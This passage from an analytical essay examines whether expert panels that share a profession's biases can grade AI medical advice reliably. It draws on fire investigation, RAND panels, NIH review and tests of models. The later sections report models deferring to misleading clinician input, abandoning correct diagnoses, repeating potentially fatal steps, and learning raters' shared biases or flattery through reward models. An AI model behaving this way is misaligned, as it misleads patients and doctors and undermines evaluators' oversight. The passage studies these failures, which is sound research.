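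Test burns showed that investigators had misread some fire damage. In 1991, prosecutors in Jacksonville, Florida, were preparing a murder case against a man whose house had burned down with members of his family inside. The fire investigator John Lentini and his colleagues, working for the prosecution, furnished a nearly identical house nearby and set fire to a sofa without petrol. Within about five minutes the room reached flashover, when heat building up under the ceiling ignites almost everything in the room at once. The fire left the same kinds of marks on the floor that investigators had blamed on poured fuel, and the prosecutors dropped the charges. Other experiments showed that the cracks in glass come from rapid cooling, as when firefighters spray water on a hot window.

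A later exercise, held in Las Vegas in 2005, measured how often investigators made this kind of mistake. Instructors burned two rooms, let each fire continue for about two minutes after flashover, and asked 53 fire investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. Three were right about the first room, and three were right about the second. Random guessing would produce about 13 correct answers per room, and three or fewer only about once in 4,000 attempts.

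Scores so far below chance mean that the investigators were relying on misleading signs. After flashover, a fire burns hardest where it gets the most air, often near a doorway, but many investigators had learned that the deepest burning marks the origin. A majority vote would have been even less accurate than individual answers. However, the exercise was small, and the participants lacked the witness statements and laboratory tests that a real investigation can use.

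Fire investigation corrected its standards slowly. In 1992 the National Fire Protection Association published a guide, NFPA 921, that warned against relying on several of the old signs of arson. Some investigators resisted it for years, arguing that their work depended on experience as much as on science.

### The problem of hindsight

Any list of overturned practices makes experts look worse than they were, because it leaves out the practices that survived. In the review by Prasad and colleagues, tests reaffirmed a practice nearly as often as they reversed one, and a panel would have been right to approve the reaffirmed practices. The three medical cases here are also among the best known, because so many patients received the treatments. They don't show how often expert panels approve bad advice.

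Doctors often have to decide before good evidence exists, and a reasonable choice can turn out to be wrong, so a reversal doesn't show that they judged badly. The cardiologist Jason Wasfy told The New York Times that many effective treatments began as experimental ones. A profession that adopted treatments only after large trials would avoid most reversals, but its patients would wait longer for treatments that work.

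To blame a shared bias, we would need to know that people without it judged the same evidence better at the time. The historical record rarely includes such a comparison. In 1989 Maloney wrote that no data supported routine drug treatment for patients with frequent extra heartbeats. That was also true in 1987, so an outsider who asked for the evidence could have noticed that there was none. But Maloney wrote this after seeing the deaths in CAST, and nobody knows how many outsiders would have asked.

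Antman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing recommendations only with trials that had already been published. But they combined those trials with a method that most of the textbook authors lacked. The Las Vegas exercise avoided the problem altogether, because the instructors knew the right answers in advance and recorded every investigator's choice, including the correct ones.

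### Experiments run by insiders

Members of these professions exposed many of the errors. Cardiologists worked on CAST, an orthopaedic surgeon performed the sham operations, and fire investigators burned the test house. Science-Based Medicine, discussing the review by Prasad and colleagues, contrasts medicine, which habitually tests its own practices, with alternative medicine, which seems never to abandon ineffective treatments. This is a fair defence of medicine, and it also counts against the strong claim that experts who share a bias cannot detect it, because someone in or close to the profession had to doubt a practice enough to want a trial.

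But the people who ran these experiments didn't need better judgement than their colleagues. The CAST investigators expected the drugs to save lives, and Lentini went to Jacksonville expecting to help prove arson. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call the deaths especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular rhythm. The CAST investigators discovered their mistake by counting deaths in two groups that differed only by chance and by treatment. If asked in 1987 to grade an AI answer recommending the drugs, the same cardiologists would have had to rely on the belief that their trial later refuted.

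This kind of correction also depends on people being willing to fund and permit a trial. According to CHI Health, some prominent cardiologists were aghast at the plan to give patients in CAST a placebo, because they thought it would deny those patients an established treatment. The stronger the shared belief, the harder it is to get approval for the experiment that could disprove it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that industry alone funded 9% of the trials that reversed a practice, although it funded 35% to 49% of the trials in a large US registry. Public bodies and other non-industry funders paid for most of the reversing trials.

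Once a trial's results are published, a panel can use them, though Herrera-Perez and colleagues warn that doctors give up established practices slowly and with resistance. But the collapse in flecainide sales suggests that the same nine cardiologists could have approved an AI's recommendation of the drug in 1988 and rejected it in 1990.

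## Observation of real panels: how the mix of specialties changes the verdict

We can only guess how nine cardiologists in 1987 would have graded advice about flecainide. But panels of doctors have rated thousands of other treatment decisions, and researchers have sometimes given the same decisions to panels with different members. If a profession overrates its own practices, a panel drawn only from that profession should approve them more often than a mixed panel.

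### How a RAND panel works

Many of these comparisons use a method from the US research institute RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles. The organisers begin by reviewing the research on a medical procedure and listing the clinical situations, called indications, in which a doctor might consider it. Each indication describes a type of patient in detail, such as one with two diseased heart arteries, a low to moderate risk from surgery, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. Some lists have about 200 indications and others more than 3,000.

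The organisers send the review and the list to the panellists, usually nine of them, and tell them to ignore cost. Each panellist works alone and rates every indication from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 can mean either that the harms and benefits are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge.

The panellists then meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each gets a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of everyone else's. They discuss the indications they disagree on and then rate the whole list again, still individually. The moderator does not push them towards a consensus.

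The median of the final ratings usually decides the verdict. The procedure is appropriate for that indication if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. But if the panellists are sharply divided, the verdict is "uncertain" whatever the median. Suppose five surgeons rate an operation 8 and four other doctors rate it 2. The median is 8, but the verdict is "uncertain" because the panel is split. If all nine panellists were surgeons who rated it 8, the verdict would be "appropriate".

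### The same procedures, different panels

*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compares two nine-member panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. One consisted only of chiropractors, who use manipulation in their daily work, and the other included both chiropractors and medical doctors. The all-chiropractor panel rated 1,570 indications twice, according to *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992).

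Coulter and colleagues found that the all-chiropractor panel was more likely than the mixed one to rate manipulation appropriate for a given back-pain indication. Both panels, however, rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate.

Members of a mixed panel can differ in the same way. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, reanalysed ratings by a nine-member panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. Across 782 indications, the three vascular surgeons, who perform this operation, gave an average rating of 5.1, while the six other doctors averaged 4.5. The panel also rated 221 indications for necessity, meaning whether it would be improper not to offer the operation. Here the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the others 5.8.

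A gap of 0.6 points is small on a nine-point scale, though it can move a borderline indication into another category. Three surgeons are also too few to represent their specialty. But the surgeons' ratings were closer to guidelines from vascular surgeons' own societies than the other doctors' ratings were. An organiser who checked the panel against those guidelines would therefore have concluded that the surgeons were the better judges.

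Any two panels will differ somewhat by chance. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) measured how much in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*. They set up three mixed panels for each of two procedures, choosing the members at random from lists of nominated experts. Pairs of panels agreed on whether a procedure was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios for restoring blood flow to the heart, but in only 70% to 88% for hysterectomy. After adjustment for chance, agreement was roughly 0.5 for both procedures, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers applied the ratings to real patients, the share of procedures that counted as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on which panel's ratings they used.

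The difference between one panel of chiropractors and one mixed panel could therefore be partly luck, but luck is a poor explanation for the whole body of research. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) summarises a systematic review of 22 studies on panellists' specialty or profession. The review found that people who performed a procedure were likely to approve more uses of it. Five of the studies compared single-discipline groups with mixed ones, and the mixed groups were more conservative in all five. If each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about 3% of the time.

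### Why performers approve more

A shared bias is one possible explanation for the gap. Surgeons see many patients improve after an operation and may credit the operation for recoveries that would have happened anyway, as they did with arthritic knees. Doctors who already believe in a procedure may also be more likely to train in it. But doctors who perform a procedure might favour it because they earn money from it or know more about it than anyone else. A primary care doctor, for example, may overestimate the risks of an operation that has become safer since they were in medical school.

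A large survey helps to separate these explanations. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) asked 1,058 cardiologists and primary care doctors in five US states how appropriate coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, was after a heart attack. In complicated cases, cardiologists rated angiography more appropriate than primary care doctors did. In uncomplicated cases, cardiologists who performed invasive procedures rated it more appropriate than either primary care doctors or other cardiologists did.

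Both groups of cardiologists had general knowledge of heart disease, so that can't easily explain the difference between them. Money, enthusiasm or more detailed knowledge of the procedure might. Doctors employed by health maintenance organisations, which typically provide care for a fixed fee and have little to gain from extra procedures, gave lower ratings. This fits the financial explanation, but such organisations may also attract or train more cautious doctors. Doctors in New York gave lower ratings too, which suggests local habits matter.

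Better knowledge of a procedure would not always make the doctors who perform it more willing to approve it. Surgeons deal with the complications when patients with other illnesses do badly, so they might be stricter about operating on such patients than doctors who rarely see those complications. Enthusiasm for surgery or the prospect of a fee would not make them stricter. But surgeons may also be cautious to protect their own results, which wouldn't always serve the patient.

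None of these studies fully separates the three explanations. A better test would take doctors who perform the same procedure and are equally experienced, and compare the ratings of those paid per procedure with the ratings of those on a fixed salary. They would rate the procedure for indications that a later trial had settled. A difference between the two groups would suggest that pay influenced the ratings. If both groups overrated the procedure by the same amount, a shared bias would be more likely.

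The distinction matters for AI advice because a surgeon who grades a stored answer earns nothing from the operation it recommends. If money explains most of the gap, the gap might shrink when the same people grade AI answers. Any shared bias and useful knowledge would remain.

### A stricter panel is not always right

These comparisons show that the choice of panellists changes the verdict, but not which verdict was correct. Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006) make this point in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review for the World Health Organization. They recommend mixed panels but acknowledge that the arguments for them rest largely on logic. It is reasonable to expect members' biases to balance one another, but a comparison without a known correct answer can't confirm that they do.

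A conservative panel would have been right about surgery for arthritic knees but wrong about clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. The RAND method may also make mixed panels look more cautious than their members are. If people from different fields disagree more sharply, more indications are rated "uncertain" and fewer "appropriate."

A panel's mix of specialties seems to matter less when its members all work from the same summary of good evidence. Moayyedi, Marsiglio and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Engagement and Multidisciplinary Involvement Has an Impact on Clinical Guideline Development*, compared two groups that wrote guidelines on irritable bowel syndrome. The American group consisted of ten gastroenterologists. The Canadian group had six gastroenterologists, two general practitioners, a psychologist, a psychiatrist, a methodologist and a patient. The groups met within a week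 of each other, and the same methodologist, Moayyedi, presented the same data to both.

The two groups made the same or similar recommendations on 14 of the 15 statements that Moayyedi and colleagues compared directly. They differed on the antibiotic rifaximin, which the Americans conditionally recommended and the Canadians neither recommended nor opposed. Both groups worried about its modest benefit, its cost and antibiotic resistance. But the patient in the Canadian group pointed out that people think of antibiotics as a treatment for infection, so a prescription could mislead them about the cause of their symptoms. The general practitioners found this point persuasive, but nobody in the American group raised it.

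The groups also chose different questions, with ten appearing only in the Canadian guideline and five only in the American one. Some of these differences arose because certain drugs were available in only one of the countries, not because of who was on the panels. Moayyedi and colleagues don't claim to know which group was right about rifaximin. Everyone in the Canadian group who answered a survey said the mix of professions had helped them form an opinion, which shows that they valued the mix but not that it made them more accurate.

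### What insiders know

Replacing insiders with outsiders would remove the insiders' bias, but research on grant applications suggests that outsiders would be worse at judging advice. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2013) studied almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score proposals for medical research. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

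Good scientists get cited more, so applicants with many related reviewers may simply have better proposals. To account for this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent committee members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, whose qualifications are similar.

Li also needed a measure of quality that did not depend on who got funded. Applicants to the NIH have often nearly finished the proposed research before they apply, and they publish it even if the committee turns them down. She therefore matched each application to papers that appeared too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and counted the papers and their citations.

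Bias raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1% for each additional related permanent member, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in the application's quality. But committees with such a member were also over 50% more sensitive to quality among related applicants, so strong proposals gained and weak ones lost. Li estimated that treating related applicants as unrelated would lower the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, meaning that the benefits are at least as large.

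*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment in which reviewers whose work was closer to the applicant's were harsher, not more generous. Insider bias can also do harm that Li's figures don't measure. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she warns that researchers who expect a committee to be biased against their field may put less effort into their work and applications.

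Li's estimate doesn't measure how well insiders would judge advice that exploits a shared bias. She measured reviewers' favouritism towards their own area, which is different from a false belief shared by scientists across that area. Her measure of quality also depends on citations, many of which come from scientists in the same area. If they all accept a mistaken theory, they may cite work based on it, and the reviewers who funded that work will look well informed.

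A panel's expected squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$, where $b$ is the members' shared bias, $\sigma$ is each member's noise and $n$ is the number of members. This formula shows when outsiders are worth using even though they know the subject less well. Suppose nine insiders each have a noise of 1 point and share a bias of 0.5 points on ordinary answers and 3 points on answers that exploit their beliefs. Nine outsiders have no shared bias but twice as much noise. The insiders' expected squared error is then about 0.36 on ordinary answers and 9.11 on answers that exploit their beliefs, while the outsiders' is about 0.44 on both.

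| Panel of nine | Ordinary answer | Answer that exploits the insiders' bias |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 0.36 | 9.11 |
| Outsiders | 0.44 | 0.44 |

On these figures, the outsiders do better overall if more than about 1% of the answers exploit the insiders' bias. But outsiders can share misconceptions too. If they misjudge every answer by 1 point in the same direction, their error rises to 1.44 and that threshold rises to about 12%. Organisers won't usually know what percentage of the answers exploit the insiders' bias, which is a good reason to include both kinds of rater.

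### Who should sit on the panel

A cross-disciplinary panel is most useful when its outsiders know the fact the insiders lack. For the survival argument, those outsiders might be statisticians or epidemiologists who work on screening. Suppose that 60% of them would see the flaw, compared with 24% of doctors, and that members judge independently. Replacing four of the nine doctors with these experts raises the chance that at least one member sees the flaw from 92% to 99%. The chance that a majority sees it rises only from 4% to 25%, so the mixed panel would still usually vote to approve the answer.

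Organisers should therefore report each profession's ratings separately as well as the panel's overall score. Herrin and colleagues found the gap between surgeons and other doctors only by separating their ratings after the panel had given its verdict. Organisers can use such a gap to decide which answers to check against the evidence, though it doesn't show which profession is wrong.

For advice about a procedure, useful outsiders include doctors who treat the same patients without it. RAND's later panels on spinal manipulation, convened in 2015 and described in *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness*, included both experts who used manipulation or a related technique and experts who did not. Some organisers also limit the share of insiders. For a study of research on spinal cord compression in the neck, *A minimum data set* reports that no more than half of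 the panel could be spinal surgeons and at least one in five members had to have lived experience. The limit of half matters if the panel's verdict is its median rating, because five surgeons on a panel of nine can determine the median by themselves.

Many guideline committees already include several disciplines, but the mix varies a great deal. Pretorius, Bartle and colleagues (2026), in *Making clinical guidelines work for people with multiple long term conditions*, reviewed 56 guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The typical committee had 15 members from seven disciplines. About 40% of members specialised in the condition, 15% were generalists and 15% were patients or members of the public. The glaucoma committee had only two disciplines, and 67% of its members were specialists.

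Pretorius and colleagues also found that the guidelines mentioned 30% of the possible combinations with another illness of the same organ system, but only 7% of those with an illness elsewhere in the body. The researchers recommend that guideline committees include enough generalists and people who live with several conditions. More generalists might notice such gaps, although the review doesn't show that a shortage of generalists caused them. Clinical trials often exclude patients with several illnesses, so even a well-chosen committee may have little evidence to use.

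Outsiders will miss things too. They may not know that a drug dose is unusual or that a surgical complication is easy to treat, so a confident answer could mislead them. One solution is to let insiders explain such details without giving them a vote. Fretheim and colleagues describe this arrangement at NICE, where invited experts could join the discussion but did not vote or help write the final recommendations. The voting members would still depend on those experts to describe the evidence fairly.

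Including different professions on a panel doesn't guarantee that they will challenge each other. Eccles and colleagues warn that mixed groups are especially vulnerable to undue influence because their members differ in status and specialist knowledge. A nurse or statistician may give way to a senior surgeon on the point the organisers invited them to judge. Collecting ratings before the discussion, as the RAND method does, at least preserves a record of the original disagreement. An adversarial panel goes further by assigning or choosing some members to argue against the favoured answer.

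The panel studies suggest that graders in OpenAI's *GDPval*, who share an occupation on each task, may be too generous to answers that recommend that occupation's services, though none of the studies tested AI advice. Adding a few graders who work with the same clients in a different role would be a cheap check. Comparing the two groups' scores would show whether the choice of profession changes a model's ranking, even if nobody knew the correct answers.

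This check fails when the professions share an error, as many gynaecologists and epidemiologists did about hormones and heart disease. The irritable bowel groups might also have agreed on 14 statements if the evidence summary they both received had been wrong. Outsiders can be more mistaken than insiders. Among the doctors who had arranged ovarian screening, family doctors were more likely than gynaecologists to think it useful, so adding family doctors to a panel of gynaecologists could have made the panel more likely to approve the screening.

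## Tests of AI models: whether their advice carries a profession's errors

A panel's shared bias does harm only when the advice it grades has the same bias. If a model makes mistakes that doctors don't make, a panel of doctors has a good chance of catching them. Researchers have tested separately whether models pick up errors from their training text, from the ratings used to train them, and from the person who consults them.

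### Outdated advice in medical text

Medical text includes decades of advice that later research overturned. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested whether models repeat it. They collected the abstracts of systematic reviews published since 2000 by Cochrane, an international organisation that updates many of its reviews as new evidence appears. A language model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information, producing 16,501 questions. For 512 of the topics, an updated review reached a different verdict from an earlier one. Two annotators, one a physician, checked every verdict in this smaller set, called MedChangeQA.

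Vladika and colleagues put the questions to eight models released between August 2023 and January 2025, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models had to answer from memory, and they gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions.

That figure is less striking than it sounds, because a model guessing at random among three verdicts would give the outdated one 33% of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match the outdated verdict on 46% of the questions and the newest on 31%. Six of the eight models matched the outdated verdicts slightly better than the newest ones, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 did the opposite. These results are stronger evidence that the models knew little about the questions than that they preferred old answers.

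The training text offers better evidence that old findings have an advantage. OLMo 2's training text is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often each review's title appeared in it. Older reviews appeared more often, having had longer to spread across the web. On the full set of questions, the models' average scores were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The models' training text ran to 2023, so it could have included most of the newer reviews.

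An outdated answer can reflect a past lack of evidence rather than a false belief. The most common change in MedChangeQA was from not enough information to a clear verdict. In 2011, for example, Cochrane's reviewers wanted larger studies of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections, and by 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. A model that gave the 2011 answer would be out of date, but doctors would have no mistaken belief that led them to favor that answer.

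False advice exploits a shared bias only if the panel still believes it. Outdated advice to give flecainide after a heart attack would alarm cardiologists now, but many gynaecologists still believed in ovarian screening years after the trial, so advice in favour of it would have matched their view. MedChangeQA compares models' answers with Cochrane reviews rather than with doctors' answers, so it can't show how many of the outdated answers a panel would accept.

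### Giving the model the new guideline

If the problem is old text, supplying the new evidence should help. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChronoEvo in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They traced 275 clinical guidelines across versions and extracted 1,709 changes to individual recommendations. Some changes added a recommendation, and others replaced one, altered a dose or restricted which patients should receive a treatment. In the main test, each model received the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 then judged whether the model's answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important in the revision.

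The 14 models ranged from small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026. Sol was the strongest. Its answers reflected the change in 98.0% of cases but applied it fully in only 77.9%, and they were clinically correct in 91.6%.

Repeating outdated advice probably explains little of this gap. Zeng and colleagues examined the errors of a much weaker model, Qwen3-4B. It applied the change fully in 58.5% of its answers and kept outdated content in only 5.9%. More often, its answers left out a detail or condition, or stated a recommendation too strongly or too weakly. Longer recommendations were harder to apply in full, as one would expect if the main problem was completeness. Two clinicians checked 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong.

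Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when the new guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when it had added something new. Guidelines often change in the first way when doctors become less sure of a practice, so a model may be most likely to keep old advice when doctors have begun to doubt it. But telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the overall rate of outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%. Old advice seems to account for a fairly small share of the errors when someone supplies the right guideline.

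### Shared rules of thumb

Models could also make the same reasoning errors as doctors. One well-documented error among doctors is anchoring, the tendency to stick to an early impression despite later evidence. AHRQ PSNet's *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023) describes a study of patients with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. When the first note mentioned heart failure, doctors were less likely to test for a blood clot in the lungs, or took longer to do so.

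Early tests of models gave mixed results. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024) added common clinical biases to 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The added biases badly affected Llama 2 but had much less effect on GPT-4. PsyPost reports that in Wang and Redelmeier's test of ten biases, Gemini 1.0 Pro was also biased, but its pattern of biases differed from both GPT-4's and doctors'. Models that learn from similar text evidently don't always make similar errors.

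Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, compared newer models directly with people. They tested a bias closely related to anchoring, in which one vivid detail draws attention away from the most likely diagnosis. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days, and the intended answer is an ordinary respiratory infection. A second version keeps the same four possible answers but adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, which brings malaria to mind.

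The researchers gave 21 such cases to 22 models and 47 clinicians, including some medical students. The frontier models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Group | Chose the tempting diagnosis without the detail | Chose it with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% |
| All 22 models | 1.4% | 84.9% |
| Three frontier models | 0.1% | 59.4% |

The detail swayed the clinicians and the models in the same direction, but it swayed the models much more. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes to treat them all alike. In a larger set of 100 cases, telling the frontier models to focus on common causes reduced the rate at which they chose the tempting diagnosis from 50.7% to 25.6%.

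The tempting diagnosis also may not always have been a mistake. A doctor should test for malaria promptly when someone develops a fever after a trip to Nigeria, even if another infection is more likely. Nadkarni and Omar asked for the most probable diagnosis, and physicians on their team removed or revised cases in which the detail might have made the tempting diagnosis correct. As independent support, they point out that clinicians chose the intended answer 86.3% of the time when the detail was left out, but that rate fell to 54.6% when it was included.

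If the intended answers are right, a panel would not usually share this error. If each of nine clinicians independently had a 27.8% chance of choosing the tempting diagnosis in every case, a majority would choose it only about 7% of the time. The risk of a majority error is greater if most clinicians choose the tempting diagnosis in some cases and almost none do in others. Reading the model's explanation might also make the tempting diagnosis more convincing to a clinician.

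Models can also anchor on a number. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to estimate intensive-care patients' risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They gave the model an earlier estimate along with each patient's data, and changed only that estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's own estimate by 26.2 points on average.

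It is reasonable for an earlier estimate to influence the model somewhat, because it may reflect information missing from the current data. The model was barely better than chance at this task, so it had little else to rely on. But misleading earlier estimates made it considerably less accurate than helpful ones did. If a doctor supplies the earlier estimate, the doctor's error could carry over into what looks like a fresh assessment.

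### Advice that follows the doctor who asks

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examines how a doctor's opinions affect a model's diagnosis. The researchers used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran some models at several reasoning settings, which made 21 versions in total. Each version saw each case alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and then with a misleading list like an inexperienced doctor might write. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis each time.

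The expert's list increased the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while the misleading list reduced it by 5.4 points. This difference may not mean that good input helps much more than bad input hurts, because the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis and a model could improve just by copying it. The misleading list omitted the correct diagnosis, but a model that had already found it could stay correct by keeping it in its answer.

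The effect also varied widely around the average. The misleading list lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points and had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-5's score fell by 10.4 points without extra reasoning, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

The misleading lists also included harmful next steps, which independent clinicians had graded by how much harm they could cause. Over 20 attempts, the models on average repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, but only 5.3% in more than half of the attempts. GPT-4o did much worse, repeating 77.8% at least once and 29.6% that often.

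In another test, the simulated clinician argued with the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched from a correct diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so about 6% to 7% of the time, but when their own diagnosis was wrong, they accepted the correct one only about 27% of the time. Making a model less likely to adopt a doctor's errors can therefore make it less likely to accept the doctor's corrections.

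Patients can have this kind of influence as well as doctors. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports that the accuracy of six models fell markedly in consultations with simulated patients who showed cognitive biases, while conversation with an unbiased patient made little difference.

Lopez and colleagues tested the influence of one doctor's mistake, not of a belief held across a profession. But the same mechanism could spread a shared error. If nine doctors each mention the same mistaken belief when they consult a model, all nine may receive answers that support it, and each may take their answer as independent confirmation.

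In one simple remedy, the researchers had the clinician's message begin by admitting a lack of confidence. In tests on three models, this recovered the diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefits of good input. But doctors are least likely to volunteer such doubts about something their whole profession believes.

### Training on biased ratings

The model that developers train to predict experts' ratings is called a reward model. With enough ratings, the reward model that makes the smallest squared errors predicts the average rating for each kind of answer $x$, which in the earlier notation is its quality plus the shared bias:

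$$f(x) = E[r \mid x] = q(x) + b(x)$$

Individual noise in the experts' scores averages out because nothing in the answer predicts it, but the reward model learns their shared bias, which depends on what the answer says. Suppose experts correctly give an honest answer about screening a 6, but give an answer based on five-year survival a 7 when it deserves a 4. The reward model learns to score the second answer higher, and training then makes the advice model more likely to write such answers. Many developers collect comparisons instead of scores, but the result is similar if experts consistently prefer the second answer.

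A model doesn't necessarily learn every error in the ratings it is trained on. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) explains that training tends to favour simple patterns. If the correct rule is simpler than the raters' mistakes, a model may learn the rule without learning many of the mistakes. The paper cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels became more accurate than the weaker model. But a systematic error can be simple too. "Favour arguments that cite better survival" is easy to learn and would predict many doctors' ratings well. It would be even easier to learn for a model whose earlier training data included medical journals that make the argument.

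Some evidence supports this account. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed data on which answers people prefer. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

Harris and colleagues ran two small experiments, with different results. In the first, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers, and its score for even-handedness fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. This shows that a model can absorb a slant from its training examples, though here the model learned by imitating answers rather than from ratings. The scores also came from an AI model closely related to the one that wrote the slanted answers.

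The second experiment did use rewards to train a model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. The model often earned a reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. It already agreed with 47.4% of the wrong answers before training, and that rate barely changed, reaching 47.9% afterward. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer ranged from half to one and a half times the reward for correcting the user, so the incentive to flatter was weak on average. A better test for expert panels would train two copies of a model on ratings of the same medical answers, one using ratings from doctors who hold a known misconception and the other using ratings from doctors who don't.

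### When doctors and models miss the same diagnosis

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models don't simply reproduce doctors' errors. The study compared 40,762 sets of diagnoses by physicians on 2,133 written cases with the answers of five models from the GPT-4 generation. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, which Zöller and colleagues attribute mainly to people and models making different errors. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians also helped more than adding another physician, but part of the benefit arose because four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

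But physicians and models missed the same diagnoses more often than they would have by chance. Readers can use the published percentages to calculate how much more often.

| Share of cases | Model with the fewest misses | Model with the most misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model missed the correct diagnosis | 34% | 54% |
| Individual physician missed it | 49% | 49% |
| Both would miss it if their errors were independent | 17% | 26% |
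| Both missed it | 24% | 34% |

In cases where the best of these models missed the diagnosis, an individual physician missed it about 70% of the time, compared with 49% across all cases. Eckhardt and Lee's account of failing programs would predict this, since some cases are hard for everyone. The physicians' miss rate may also be overstated, because they could stop at one diagnosis while the models had to list five.

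Physicians and a model can miss the same diagnosis but give different wrong answers. If the model suggests pneumonia and the physicians suspect heart failure, all may be wrong, but the physicians have no reason to prefer the model's answer. The number of joint misses therefore overstates how often physicians would find a model's error appealing because they shared it.

More recent models may also be right where most doctors are wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* reports results from a picture-based medical quiz. On questions that fewer than 40% of physicians answered correctly, Claude 3.7 was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the physicians. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the quiz and its answers, so the model may have seen some of them in training. If the result holds up, a panel judging answers to questions like these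 would more often mark down a correct answer than approve a wrong one.

The share of answers on which a panel and a model err together is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the panel would approve. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was 8.4% when it was given the new guideline. If most doctors held the same mistaken belief in a tenth of those cases, a panel could approve about 8 wrong answers in every 1,000 because of a shared bias. The one-tenth figure is a guess, because ChronoEvo did not record what doctors believed. It would shrink over time for outdated advice, as doctors learned the new guideline, but not for a misconception that nobody was correcting. It would be higher among answers that developers had selected for their panel scores, and it also depends on whether clinicians notice errors that they would not have made themselves.

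## Tests of clinicians as graders of AI answers

Medical AI models produce far more answers than doctors have time to read, so developers often ask doctors to write grading criteria once and have another AI model apply them. The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. In such a test, a bias that doctors share affects the scores mainly through the criteria they write.

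### From opinions to points

For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test for China. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marks each criterion as met or not met. An answer's score is the points it earns as a share of the most it could earn.

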